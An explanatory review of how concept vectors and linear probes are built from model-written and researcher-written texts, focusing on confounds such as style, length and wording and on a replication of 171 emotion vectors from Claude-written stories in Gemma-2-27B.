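# Model-written stories and researcher-written vignettes as sources of concept activations in language models

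## Probes, concept vectors and the texts they are built from

A concept vector is a direction in a language model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that researchers take to represent a concept, such as grief or honesty. To find one, they record the model's activations on texts that express the concept and on texts that do not, then work out how the two sets differ. They can use the vector to check whether a new text involves the concept or to push the model's output towards it. Researchers have published such vectors for emotions, pain, truthfulness, refusal and a model's recognition that someone is testing it.

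A stimulus is a text that researchers feed to a model to record its activations. Stimuli may be self-written (by the model under study), other-model (by a different model) or researcher-written. A model can write thousands of stories, but a hundred of its stories about grief may reuse the same hospital corridor and the same short closing sentence. A person can write a matched pair, meaning two texts that differ only in the concept, but few people write hundreds of them, and people have habits of phrasing too. With either source, some other feature, called a confound, may vary along with the concept, and the vector may pick up that feature instead. Most of the direct evidence on which source suffers less from confounds dates from 2026 and concerns emotion.

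### Activations, probes and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The activation at a given layer and token is the vector of numbers that the model has computed there. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) read activations at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, over the last token of each sentence. Each activation in this model has 4,096 entries. The last token is a common choice because a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole sentence.

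A probe is a simple reader that predicts a property of the text from activations. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation h by a weight and adds up the results, which gives the score w·h. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a typical version. They subtract the average activation μ and fit w so that

p(true) = σ(w·(h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

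comes as close as possible to the labels of the training sentences. The function σ turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1, and the fitted w is the direction that they call the truth direction.

There is a way to get a direction without any fitting. Average the activations over the texts with the concept, average them over the comparison texts, and subtract:

v = μ₁ − μ₀.

The difference of means is the mean activation over texts that express a concept minus the mean over a comparison set. Marks and Tegmark introduced it for truth in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), under the name mass-mean probing, as a simple alternative to other linear probes. In studies of many concepts, the comparison set often includes the texts for all of them. The vector for grief, for example, is the mean over grief texts minus the mean over texts for all the emotions in the study. This method doesn't account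 for how widely activations vary within each set. A probe can correct for that variation, for instance by multiplying the difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance, which reduces the weight on dimensions where texts of the same class vary a lot.

The cosine similarity of two directions a and b is a·b/(|a||b|). It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. A cosine between activations has to be compared with a baseline, because activations lie in a narrow cone and so have high cosines with one another. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, fed neutral factual sentences to four small models and found average cosines between 0.69 and 0.99 among their activations. Subtracting a mean removes much of what the activations share, so almost every method for building concept vectors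 includes a subtraction.

The usual measure for detectors is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive text above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means the probe ranks the texts in almost exactly the wrong order. Such a probe is worse than guessing as a detector, but it still picks up a difference between the positive and negative texts.

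Researchers compute a probe's AUROC on held-out texts, which were not used to build it. The result is weaker evidence if the test stories share topics with the training stories, because the probe can then score well by recognising topics. In *World Properties without World Models*, a re-examination of published claims about place, time, pain and emotion, Barenholtz (2026) therefore held out a quarter of the topics in a set of emotion stories, using the same topics for every emotion. Holding out topics does not control for a style that runs through all the stories.

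A high AUROC also leaves open whether the model makes any use of the direction. Steering addresses that question. The experimenter adds the vector to the activations while the model generates text and looks for a change in the output. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, write the operation as

h → h + a‖h‖w,

where w has length 1, ‖h‖ is the length of the activation and a sets the strength. They built a series of directions that runs from the covariance-adjusted probe to the plain difference of means and tried all of them in three models, on truthfulness and sentiment. To be fair to each direction they compared effects at the same amount of disturbance to the model's predictions on neutral text. The best probe was never the best steering direction at the main layer, and in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, steering favoured directions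 closer to the difference of means. So a vector can detect well and steer badly, and a claim that one set of texts gives a "better" vector has to name the test.

### Three questions inside "self-generated"

The terms "self-generated" and "model-generated" may mean quite different things when papers apply them to stimuli. The stimuli can differ in who wrote the text, whether researchers record the activations while the model writes or when it later reads the finished text back, and whether the text depicts the concept in a character or the model acts the concept out.

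In *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal testimony, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 125 short stories for each of 23 emotions, but the activations came from a different and much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as it read all 2,875 stories. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), a paper on models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, argues for using text written by the model under study. Its reasoning is that predicting how a web page continues requires little beyond the earlier words, whereas the continuation of a model's own reasoning depends on what the model is representing at that moment. When the training text changed from web pages to the studied model's own reasoning, the score on the paper's benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.274, averaged over three runs. The gain is small, and the genre of the text changed along with its author. The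 paper also tested training an interpreter, which is a different task from computing a vector for an emotion such as grief.

A model's activations depend only on the tokens so far, so a model that rereads its own story after exactly the same prompt computes the same activations as when it wrote the story, apart from rounding. But the prompt usually differs. When the model writes, an instruction such as "write a story about a desperate man" comes before the story, and the word "desperate" can affect the activations at every later token. When researchers feed the finished story back on its own, they leave out that instruction. Activations recorded during writing therefore reflect the request as well as the story, even where the story never names the emotion.

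Jeong compared emotion vectors taken while a model writes with those taken while it reads, using about nine small models and 20 emotions. In the writing condition, the model wrote ten stories per emotion, and Jeong took the activation halfway through each. In the reading condition, the model processed three prepared passages per emotion, and he took the activation at the last token. The vectors from writing were further apart in all seven models where he could compare the two, with average pairwise cosines of 0.36 to 0.63, against 0.60 to 0.67 for reading. But the conditions also differed in who wrote the texts, how many there were and which token position was used, so the greater separation cannot be attributed to any one factor. Wide separation also does not show that the vectors represent the emotions correctly. Ten sad stories about funerals and ten happy ones about weddings would give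 well-separated vectors largely because their topics differ.

In a follow-up, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), Jeong asked whether the reading and writing procedures at least arrange the emotions in the same pattern. He tabulated the similarity between every pair of emotion vectors for each procedure, then correlated the two tables. The rank correlation was 0.091 in Mistral 7B, which is very little agreement, and 0.355 in Llama 3.1 8B, which is modest. Yet two versions of the writing procedure agreed even less, at 0.019 and 0.033, when they differed in eight settings: the number of prompts, the number of samples, random or deterministic choice of words, maximum length, token position, layer, chat formatting and the baseline to subtract. (The paper gives the precision of one version as 8-bit in the text and 16-bit in a figure caption, so precision may also have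 contributed.) Several of these settings also differ between his reading and writing procedures. The low correlations show that such details matter a great deal, but not that reading and writing engage different representations of emotion.

A story about a widow who cannot open her husband's wardrobe depicts grief, whereas a model enacts grief if it answers every question in the voice of a grieving widow. In his follow-up, Jeong used third-person passages to keep role-play and first-person generation out of the emotion vectors, because his earlier work had led him to think that both can shift the direction. Whether a text depicts or enacts an emotion doesn't depend on who wrote it, since a model can write about a character and a researcher can write a prompt that puts the model into a role. The best-known emotion vectors come from stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about characters who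 feel one of 171 emotions. These vectors are "self-generated" only in the sense that the model wrote the stories, since it did not play the characters.

To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers should have one model read texts by several authors on the same topics, at the same length and without the original instructions. To isolate the effect of writing a text rather than reading it back, they should keep the text identical and vary only whether the instruction is present.

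### What it means to isolate a concept

A direction isolates a concept if it still responds to the concept when the wording, topic, style and length of the text change, and does not respond to those features when the concept is absent. A direction for grief fails this test if it responds to grief only in stories about funerals, or if it responds to any story about a funeral, even a cheerful one.

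*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) makes the causal side of this definition explicit. In that paper, a feature of the activation derives from the concept if changing the concept, along with the text changes that follow from it, changes the feature. A probe is trained only to predict the label, and in natural text many features predict the label without deriving from the concept.

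In an early and influential paper, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) warned that a probe can succeed for the wrong reason. They studied probes that read parts of speech from the language model ELMo. As a control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can solve this task only by memorising which word got which tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. A linear probe and a small neural network with one hidden layer were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, at 97.2% and 97.3%. On the random tags, the linear probe reached 71.2% and the network 92.8%, giving selectivities of 26.0 and 4.5 percentage points.

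*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepted the need for controls but objected to this one because it gives each word a fixed random tag. A word like "love" is then always a noun or always a verb, which makes the task very unlike real language. Control tasks have a more basic limitation for concept vectors. They measure how much a probe can memorise, and a difference of means can memorise almost nothing. It can still produce a misleading vector if the labels correlate with a confound in the texts, but random labels will not reveal this because randomising them also removes that correlation.

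A probe can classify well by relying on features that merely accompany its concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 visual concepts, such as "horse" or "car", on an image-classification network. For each concept, they then collected images that the probe had wrongly accepted (for horses, perhaps fields and fences) and trained a second probe on those images, labelled as if they contained the concept. This second probe had never seen an example of the concept, yet it classified real test images with 74% accuracy, against 81% for the ordinary probe and 50% for guessing. The average cosine between the two probes' directions was 0.62. These numbers come from images and shouldn't be applied to stories about grief, but accuracy can mislead in the same way for any probe.

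Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe trained to maximise the margin, the gap between the two classes, can use correlated features even when the concept itself is easy to read. Suppose the concept separates the classes perfectly, with the nearest examples at +1 and −1 along its axis, and these examples also lie at +1 and −1 along an unrelated style axis. A probe along the concept axis has a margin of 1. Tilting it 45 degrees towards the style increases the margin to 1.41, so training tilts the probe even though its accuracy was already 100%. The difference of means does not maximise the margin, but it absorbs style in a different way.

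### A toy example with style

Let the activation for a text be

h = y·u + s·w,

where u is the direction of the concept and w the direction of some style, say a lyrical tone. Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. The number y is 1 if the text expresses the concept and 0 otherwise, and s does the same for the style. Now suppose that 80% of the positive texts are lyrical and 20% of the negative ones are. The positive mean is u + 0.8w, the negative mean is 0.2w, and their difference is u + 0.6w. Its cosine with the true direction u is 1/√(1 + 0.36), or 0.86, an error of about 31 degrees.

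Whether anyone notices depends on how strongly the style shows in the activations. The table gives the score of each kind of text along the difference of means, first with the style as strong as the concept and then with the style twice as strong. In the second case, h = y·u + 2s·w, the difference of means is u + 1.2w, and its cosine with u is only 0.64.

| Text | Style as strong as concept | Style twice as strong |
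|---|---|---|
| Concept and style | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Concept only | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Style only | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, every text with the concept scores higher than every text without it, so AUROC is 1 and does not reveal the fault. In the right-hand column, AUROC is still 0.96 on held-out texts with the same 80/20 mix, which most papers would report as a good result. But it drops to 0 when plain texts with the concept are compared with lyrical texts without it.

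Balancing removes the error. If the same share of positive and negative texts is lyrical, the style terms cancel and the difference of means is exactly u. Researchers try to achieve this by using matched pairs or by asking for stories on the same topics for every emotion, but they can balance only the features they have thought of.

There is also a problem that balancing cannot reach. Suppose the model represents the concept somewhat differently inside the lyrical style, so that lyrical texts with the concept get an additional component z:

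h = y·u + s·w + y·s·z.

If every text in the study is lyrical, style is balanced across the two sides of the comparison. The term w therefore cancels, and the difference of means is u + z. If z is as long as u and perpendicular to it, the cosine between this difference and u is 0.71. The resulting vector is specific to the lyrical style, and adding more lyrical texts will not correct it. The same problem could arise when all the stories come from a single author, whether model or human.

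Truth directions supply a real case. Bürger and colleagues approximate the activation of a statement on topic i as

h ≈ μᵢ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P,

where τ is +1 for true and −1 for false statements, and p is +1 for affirmative sentences ("The city of Paris is in France") and −1 for negated ones (with "not"). The vector t_G is a general truth direction, while t_P reverses with the negation. From affirmative sentences alone, the difference of means is 2(t_G + t_P), however well the topics are balanced. From negated sentences alone it is 2(t_G − t_P). Only a mixture of the two recovers t_G, which separated true from false in both kinds of sentence with an AUROC of 0.98.

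Poulis and colleagues later traced the same failure through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, a probe trained on affirmative sentences about cities was almost perfect on held-out sentences of the same form. On negated sentences, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but by the middle layers it worked on both forms. They conclude that the two directions of similar weight found by Bürger and colleagues belong to a transitional stage around layer 12, the layer used in that study. Whether a set of texts isolates a concept can therefore depend on the layer.

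Wording can have a similar effect. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built difference-of-means vectors for a model's recognition that it is being tested, using six phrasings that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use. The task text inside each phrasing was byte-for-byte identical. Two vectors from the same pair of phrasings, each computed on a different half of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Vectors from different pairs of phrasings had an average cosine of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. A single task was enough to recover a phrasing's own vector at 0.99, so adding a hundred more would have made the result look more reliable without changing it. Noël also adapted the control-task idea to these vectors. Since they involve no training to control for, he took directions that carry no information about testing and scored them on the benchmark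 that earlier studies had used. These directions reproduced a substantial part of the published scores.

Another control replaces the language model with static word vectors. These are learned from which words occur together, and each word has the same vector in every context. Barenholtz argues that if the average of these vectors over a story is enough to identify the emotion, then decoding the emotion from the language model cannot by itself show that the model represents anything beyond associations between words.

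### A toy example with length

Most story-based methods average activations over many tokens, so the length of the text affects the score. Suppose a story spends its first 50 tokens on the setting, and grief appears only after that, at full strength in every token. The average over a text of N tokens is then (N − 50)/N of full strength. This is 50% for a text of 100 tokens and 87.5% for one of 400, so the same grief scores 1.75 times as high in the longer text.

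The problem is worse if text length correlates with the concept. Suppose the first 50 tokens of every text share a component c, perpendicular to u and equal to it in magnitude, and that positive texts are 400 tokens long and negative texts 100. The openings contribute 0.125c to the positive mean and 0.5c to the negative mean, so the difference of means is 0.875u − 0.375c. This vector has a cosine of 0.92 with u, and it scores texts partly on how small a share of their tokens is in the opening.

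A common remedy is to start the average later. *Reading Between The Lines* averages from token 50 onwards to reduce the influence of the formatting around the prompt, and the 171-emotion method also starts at the 50th token. In the toy example, this restores the full signal at both lengths. In a real story, however, the emotion may appear at token 20 or at token 200, and a two-sentence vignette may end before token 50. Reading only the last token avoids the dilution, but the result then depends heavily on how the text ends.

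## Stories written by Claude for 171 emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) computed the 171 emotion vectors in *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study from Anthropic, which develops Claude. They used activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the stories, so the stories were self-written. Hollowell (2026) repeated the procedure in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again wrote the stories, but the activations came from Google's Gemma-2-27B, which makes the stories other-model text. The details of the original study below come from Hollowell's paper, which reproduces the original prompts and lists each setting he inherited.

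Gemma-2-27B is a base model, meaning that Google trained it only to predict text. Hollowell chose it so that the vectors could not be a product of assistant training.

### From stories to vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 premises, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence or a tenant who receives an eviction notice. Claude wrote 12 stories for every pairing of an emotion with a premise, which makes 205,200 stories, or 1,200 per emotion. The original team did not release its stories, so Hollowell had Claude write a new set from the same prompt.

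Using the same premises for every emotion controls for topic, because a fence or an eviction contributes equally to the average activations for every emotion. The rest of the plot still depends on the emotion, because Claude has to invent events that fit the emotion to the premise. A blissful story about an eviction notice needs a reason for the bliss, perhaps a better flat or a new lover, and a terrified one needs different events.

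Under the prompt, Claude must not use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, and must convey the emotion only through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and the situation. Without this ban, a vector for "afraid" could simply detect the word "afraid". The ban does not cover other words that tend to accompany fear, such as "trembling" or "footsteps". Claude must also vary its phrasing and mix first-person and third-person narration. If that mix is similar across emotions, grammatical person will not correlate with the emotion.

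The researchers then run each story through the model under study and average its activations from the 50th token onwards, since the emotion may not be apparent before that. They give "the" as much weight as "sobbed", and they don't correct for any systematic difference in length between stories about different emotions.

To get the vector for an emotion, the researchers average over its 1,200 stories and subtract the average over all 171 emotions. A simple model shows what this cancels. Let the averaged activation for a story about emotion e on topic t be

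h = c + u_e + w_e + b_t + g_et.

Here c is what all the stories share (English, fiction, Claude's general voice), u_e is the emotion, w_e is any manner of writing that Claude reserves for that emotion, b_t is the topic, and g_et is what Claude invents to fit this emotion to this topic. After averaging over topics and subtracting the overall mean, c and b_t vanish:

v_e = (u_e − ū) + (w_e − w̄) + (g_e − ḡ),

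where g_e is the average of g_et over the topics and a bar marks an average over the emotions. So the subtraction takes out a style that runs through all the stories, and it leaves in a style that comes and goes with the emotion. If Claude writes panic in short, breathless sentences and nostalgia in long ones, sentence length becomes part of both vectors.

The subtraction also makes each vector relative to the list. It removes whatever all 171 emotions have in common, including what distinguishes emotional text from unemotional text. The list is unbalanced, with 93 of the 171 emotions on the unpleasant side of Gemma's main axis of pleasantness, which Hollowell attributes to the choice of words rather than to the model. The vector for "calm" is therefore a departure from a slightly unpleasant average, not from a neutral state.

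The last step uses neutral dialogues. Claude writes conversations between a person and an AI assistant about code, facts and practical tasks, under instructions to exclude every trace of emotion. Hollowell used 500 of them, five for each of the same 100 topics. The researchers then compute the principal components of the model's activations on these dialogues. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to the first, and so on. They keep as many components p₁, …, p_k as it takes to explain half the variance and remove them from every emotion vector:

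v′ = v − (v·p₁)p₁ − … − (v·p_k)p_k.

The idea is that neutral dialogues differ in topic, format and register but not in emotion, so the directions along which they differ can be projected out of the emotion vectors. In Gemma, this removed 18% of the variance in the vectors. However, the projection can only remove variation that occurs in the dialogues. Assistant conversations about code have no suspense or narrator, so features of fictional style, such as the breathless sentences of panic, may well remain. The projection could also remove some genuine emotion if the model uses the same direction for, say, informality in dialogues and playfulness in stories. It made little difference to Gemma's main results. The correlation between the vectors and human ratings of pleasantness was 0.68 before the projection and 0.72 after.

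### Results on Gemma

Hollowell first checked that the stories depict the emotions they are supposed to. He drew ten stories for each of 30 randomly chosen emotions and coded all 300 himself. The labelled emotion was clear in 298. In one of the other two, the situation implied exasperation but the story never showed it, and in the other a character who should have been perplexed came across as guilty. None of the 300 used its emotion word or an obvious variant, though the rate in the full set could still be about 1%, or some 2,000 stories. The check did not cover synonyms, which the prompt also bans, and because Hollowell was the only coder, there is no measure of agreement. The check is good evidence that the emotion is present in the stories, but it was not designed to find out what else varies with the emotion.

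Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how activated the person feeling them is). Rage and elation are both high in arousal but differ in valence. Hollowell computed the principal components of the 171 vectors at layer 31 of 46, about two thirds of the way through the model, to match the original study's depth. The first component ran from terrified and hysterical to optimistic and cheerful, and the second from nostalgic and serene to playful and outraged. He then correlated the emotions' positions on these axes with Russell and Mehrabian's 1977 ratings, which cover 45 of the 171 words. The table also includes a baseline taken from Gemma before any of its layers run.

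| Measure | Claude, original study | Gemma, layer 31 | Gemma, input embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance on first component | about 27% | 26.7% | 23.1% |
| Variance on second component | about 14% | 13.4% | 14.5% |
| Correlation with human valence | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Correlation with human arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

With only 45 emotions, the 95% intervals for Gemma are wide (0.54 to 0.85 for valence and 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal), and both original values fall within them. Hollowell also sorted the vectors into ten families, which resembled the original ones, particularly for joy, anger and fear, but about a third of the assignments changed when he reran the sorting with a different random seed.

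This agreement means that a model can arrange the emotions in much the same way without having written the stories. It does not test whether a model's own stories give different results from another model's, because Claude wrote both sets and the two models that read them differ in developer, architecture and training. The agreement could arise because Claude and Gemma learned similar representations of emotion, or because the words of the stories make the arrangement so plain that almost any reader would recover it.

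Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, even though the correlations of 0.67 and 0.66 nearly match. He had required that an axis hold up across different numbers of emotions and across layers, and arousal did neither. When he recomputed the components from the 45 rated emotions alone, arousal no longer lined up with the second one. With random subsets of 27 emotions, it failed to line up with the second component in two cases out of three, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. Across layers, its correlation with the second component changed sign several times before settling at layer 27. Valence was stable in both tests. His caution seems right, since a researcher with a shorter list of emotions or an earlier layer would have concluded that the model has no arousal axis.

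### How much the words alone reveal

The right-hand column of the table is relevant to both explanations. Before its first layer, Gemma converts each token into a vector, the input embedding, which does not depend on the surrounding words. Hollowell averaged these embeddings over the same stories, again from the 50th token, and applied the same subtraction and the same kind of projection. The average depends only on which tokens occur and how often, so it does not represent word order, sentences or characters.

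The valence correlation was already 0.48. The cosine between "afraid" and "scared" was 0.960, against 0.987 at layer 31, and the full table of similarities between emotions had a cosine of 0.882 with the table at layer 31. So the ban on emotion words did not stop the vocabulary from giving the emotion away, and near-synonyms get near-identical vectors before the model has processed a single sentence. Anyone who cites that arrangement as evidence that a model understands emotion has to show what the later layers add to it. (Static word vectors learned outside any language model allow a similar check, as Barenholtz argues.)

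Only arousal was mostly missing from the embeddings but strong at layer 31. Hollowell concludes that the network has to compute arousal itself. The data support this, although 45 emotions don't allow much precision. A standard approximation puts the 95% interval for the embedding value of 0.18 at roughly −0.12 to 0.45, which ends just below the interval at layer 31. For valence, the embedding interval is 0.22 to 0.68, which overlaps with the one at layer 31. Awkwardly, arousal is also the measure that failed the stability test, even though it has the strongest evidence of coming from the model's own processing.

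Some evidence suggests that the vectors represent more than the words of the stories. Hollowell multiplied each vector by the matrix that Gemma uses to turn activations into next-token predictions, to list the tokens the vector promotes. For "proud" the top five were "proud", "proudly", "prou", "proudest" and "beaming". For "nervous" they were all forms of "anxiety" and "nervousness". The stories almost never contain the word they illustrate, so the vector for "proud" is linked to the concept's name even though it came from stories that only showed the behaviour. Other lists were less consistent. "Loving" gave "goofy" and "tenderness" followed by fragments and foreign words, and "guilty" gave "guilt" followed by tokens with no apparent connection. The link from "beaming" to "proud" could also come from word association, so the lists do not rule out the simpler explanation.

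### What the vectors respond to in other texts

If a vector isolates an emotion, it should respond to that emotion in texts that Claude did not write. Hollowell ran the vectors over 47,274 documents from four public collections of general text and chatbot conversations, about 25 million tokens, and found the token on which each vector scored highest. For 90 of the 171 vectors (52.6%), that token was a bare numeral, a punctuation mark or symbol, whitespace, or a function word such as "the". He treats this as a minimum because he didn't judge the remaining peaks. Those fall on content words such as "pounding", which may describe a heart or a hammer.

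The numerals come from placeholders such as NAME_1, which one of the collections uses in place of people's names. 36 vectors peaked on the digit in a placeholder, often in an emotional sentence. Eight of the ten vectors in a group related to joy peaked on the same digit in the same document. In 148 cases, a vector's emotion word occurred in one of its 20 top documents, but the highest score fell on that word in only 9 of them. This may be because the vectors come from stories that avoid the word.

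As a control, Hollowell ran the same process on 200 random directions, and 66.0% of their peaks fell on uninformative tokens, compared with 51.5% for the emotion vectors. Such peaks are therefore common for any direction in this model, and the emotion vectors do better than chance. Some of the peaks may also be functional, since Tigges and colleagues (2023) found in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* that models summarize sentiment at punctuation and names. In either case, the highest-scoring token is a poor guide to where the emotion is in a text.

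The vectors did better on whole passages. Hollowell judged that they mostly find emotional passages, but most of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotion, and both lists included a patent for a combustion engine. He also compared each vector's average score on its own stories with its scores on ordinary text. The stories scored higher for all 171 vectors, by at least 1.01 standard deviations and by a median of 2.08. Some gap is guaranteed because the vectors were built from those same stories, and part of it may reflect genre, since the stories are fiction and most of the ordinary text presumably isn't. A comparison with stories about other emotions would have been a stricter test.

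Hollowell also measured how closely the scores of each pair of emotion vectors rise and fall together over 831,703 tokens of natural text. These measurements correlated at 0.907 with the cosines between the vectors. This result is weaker than it looks, because two directions with a high cosine give similar scores to almost any text, whatever they represent. It shows that the geometry carries over to new texts, but cannot show that it is about emotion.

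The most telling case is the vectors for fear. Hollowell listed the top 20 passages for each of 16 fear vectors. The 320 entries contained only 72 distinct peaks, and "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 passages. He describes the group as behaving like a "single racing-heart detector". A racing heart can also be a sign of exertion, excitement or illness, and it is the kind of sign that Claude was prompted to write.

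### Emotion as Claude writes it

Hollowell cautions that his vectors show how Gemma represents emotion as Claude writes it in fiction, and may not describe how Gemma represents emotion in text that people write. He deliberately kept Claude as the author because, if each model wrote its own stories, he could not separate differences in the stories from differences in how the models represent emotion. With only one author, however, he cannot measure the author's influence. He proposes repeating the study with a second model's stories or with human-written vignettes, and notes that van der Ben and colleagues (2026) found that the strength of the arousal axis changed with the set of stories.

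This limit matters more if Claude writes about emotion in a narrow range of ways. Researchers have suspected since the first chatbots that model-written fiction is uniform. *Unstructured Minds, Predictable Machines* (Dzhubaeva, Trinley and Pissani, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which Beguš compared 250 human stories with 80 by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found the models' stories formulaic and similar in theme. Tian and colleagues also reported in 2024 that model-written stories were low in tension and uniformly positive. Those models are out of date, but measurements on models from 2025 and 2026 show similar patterns.

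Model-written stories still repeat plots. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, collected human stories of 200 to 300 words from an internet forum and had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, each write two stories for each of the same 44 prompts. An automatic judge compared a reference story with two candidates for the same prompt and picked the one with the more similar plot. When one candidate came from the same model as the reference, the judge picked it 80 to 90% of the time for most models. When the reference and one candidate were both by people, the judge picked the human candidate only 30.8% of the time, so a human story's plot was usually more similar to a model's than to another person's. The judge agreed with human annotators on 82% of a sample of 100 comparisons, and the annotators showed the same preferences.

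The emotion prompt relies on asking for variety, which has only a limited effect. D K and Hatzel showed each model all the earlier stories for a prompt, including those by other models, and told it to write something as different as possible. Stories by the same model became less alike, but model-written stories remained far closer to each other than to human ones. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random, had little effect on models with preference training.

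*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) used 44,782 stories by 20 models to calculate the chance that two randomly chosen characters from the same model share a name. Without any countermeasure, the chance averaged 7.3%, about the same as if names were drawn evenly from a list of 14. When the most overused names were banned, the models overused other names instead, and more of the names were invented. Repeated names do little harm to emotion vectors if they are spread evenly across the emotions, because the subtraction cancels them. But banning the word "afraid" may likewise lead Claude to fall back on a few substitutes. Those substitutes would differ from emotion to emotion, so the subtraction would not cancel them.

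The closest evidence on how models write emotion comes from *StoryScope*, by Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026). They derived a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories and had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, write stories from the same prompts. Sonnet 4.6 is the successor to the model that wrote the emotion stories. Gemini 3 Flash, also one of the five models, then answered 304 questions about each story's narrative, and its answers agreed well with those of human readers on a sample. Emotion came through physical sensations and bodily metaphors in 81% of the model-written stories and 38% of the human ones. Human authors used explicit emotion labels 29% of the time, compared with 8% for models. The model-written stories also described more smells and were more likely to use the setting to reflect a character's inner state.

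The models therefore already tend to describe tight chests and dim light without being asked, and the emotion prompt strengthens this tendency by ruling out direct statements of the emotion. "I was so scared" expresses fear clearly, but a fear vector built from Claude's stories is based on no texts of that kind. Whether the vector still detects fear in such a sentence has to be tested, and the low rate of peaks on emotion words doesn't settle it.

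Russell and colleagues also found that, across all their features, human stories lay about a fifth further from their common centre than the models' stories did from theirs. Claude had the most uniform narrative voice of the six sources, and the intensity of events rose least during its stories. This smaller rise may make its stories a worse source of vectors for high-arousal emotions, though nobody has tested this. The stories in the study averaged nearly 5,000 words, and Claude may write differently in shorter vignettes.

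*CASPER in the Machine* (2026) compared characters in human stories with characters in stories by models of eight sizes. It found that the model-written characters were more stylised and more often reached a definite conclusion by the end. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cautions that finding stories flat in such comparisons does not show whether the cause is predictable topics, smoothed-out emotion, converging styles or a mixture of these. The distinction matters for emotion vectors because balanced premises address predictable topics but not smoothed-out emotion.

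Even fairly repetitive stories can give a stable average. If any two of the 12 stories for the same emotion and premise have a correlation of 0.5, the usual formula for grouped samples, n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), makes the 1,200 stories for each emotion equivalent to 1,200/6.5, or about 185 independent ones. Features that recur in nearly all the stories for one emotion but seldom in the others are a bigger problem. If Claude gives most of its frightened characters a racing heart, the fear vector will include that feature at full strength, and another thousand stories won't remove it.

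These studies compare each model with many human writers rather than one. Russell and colleagues used the writers of thousands of published stories, and D K and Hatzel used a forum. A group is bound to be more varied than one writer. A researcher who writes a hundred vignettes alone also has favourite gestures and sentence patterns, and could turn out to be as uniform as Claude.

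## Two models reading their own stories and each other's

Separating the writer's influence from the reader's requires each model to read its own stories and another model's. Van der Ben and colleagues ran this experiment with two instruction-tuned open models of about eight billion parameters, the Swiss model Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. In this section, "Gemma" refers to the second model, which is newer and smaller than the Gemma-2-27B that Hollowell studied. Each model wrote 1,539 stories, nine for each of the 171 emotions, using a prompt much like the original study's. Both models then read both sets.

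At every layer, the researchers computed the emotion vectors and their principal components. They correlated the first component with human ratings of valence and the second with ratings of arousal. The table gives the highest correlation in each condition, with its layer in brackets.

| Reader | Writer | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Apertus | 0.72 (23) | 0.21 (1) |
| Apertus | Gemma | 0.76 (31) | 0.45 (26) |
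| Gemma | Gemma | 0.83 (16) | 0.43 (36) |
| Gemma | Apertus | 0.79 (13) | 0.20 (40) |

These values come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives slightly lower arousal peaks for the models' own stories, 0.17 for Apertus and 0.41 for Gemma. The 0.17 matches the appendix when the first layer is excluded. The abstract gives valence peaks of 0.76 and 0.83. The 0.76 is for Apertus and comes from Gemma's stories, not its own.

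Averaged over the two readers, the valence correlation is 0.78 both on a model's own stories and on the other model's. For arousal it is 0.32 on own stories and 0.33 on the other's, or 0.29 and 0.33 with the figures from the main text. These averages show no sign that a model gives better vectors when it reads its own writing. The choice of writer matters much more, especially for arousal, where the average correlation is 0.44 with Gemma's stories and 0.21 with Apertus's. That gap is about the same whichever model reads the stories. For valence, the averages are 0.80 with Gemma's stories and 0.76 with Apertus's.

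A correlation with human ratings does not measure the quality of a story, so it does not show that Gemma is the better writer. If Gemma uses exclamation marks only for excited and furious characters, part of the arousal axis in both models would reflect punctuation. The researchers suggest that cues to arousal are unevenly distributed across the two sets of stories, which would fit Gemma writing either more vividly or more formulaically.

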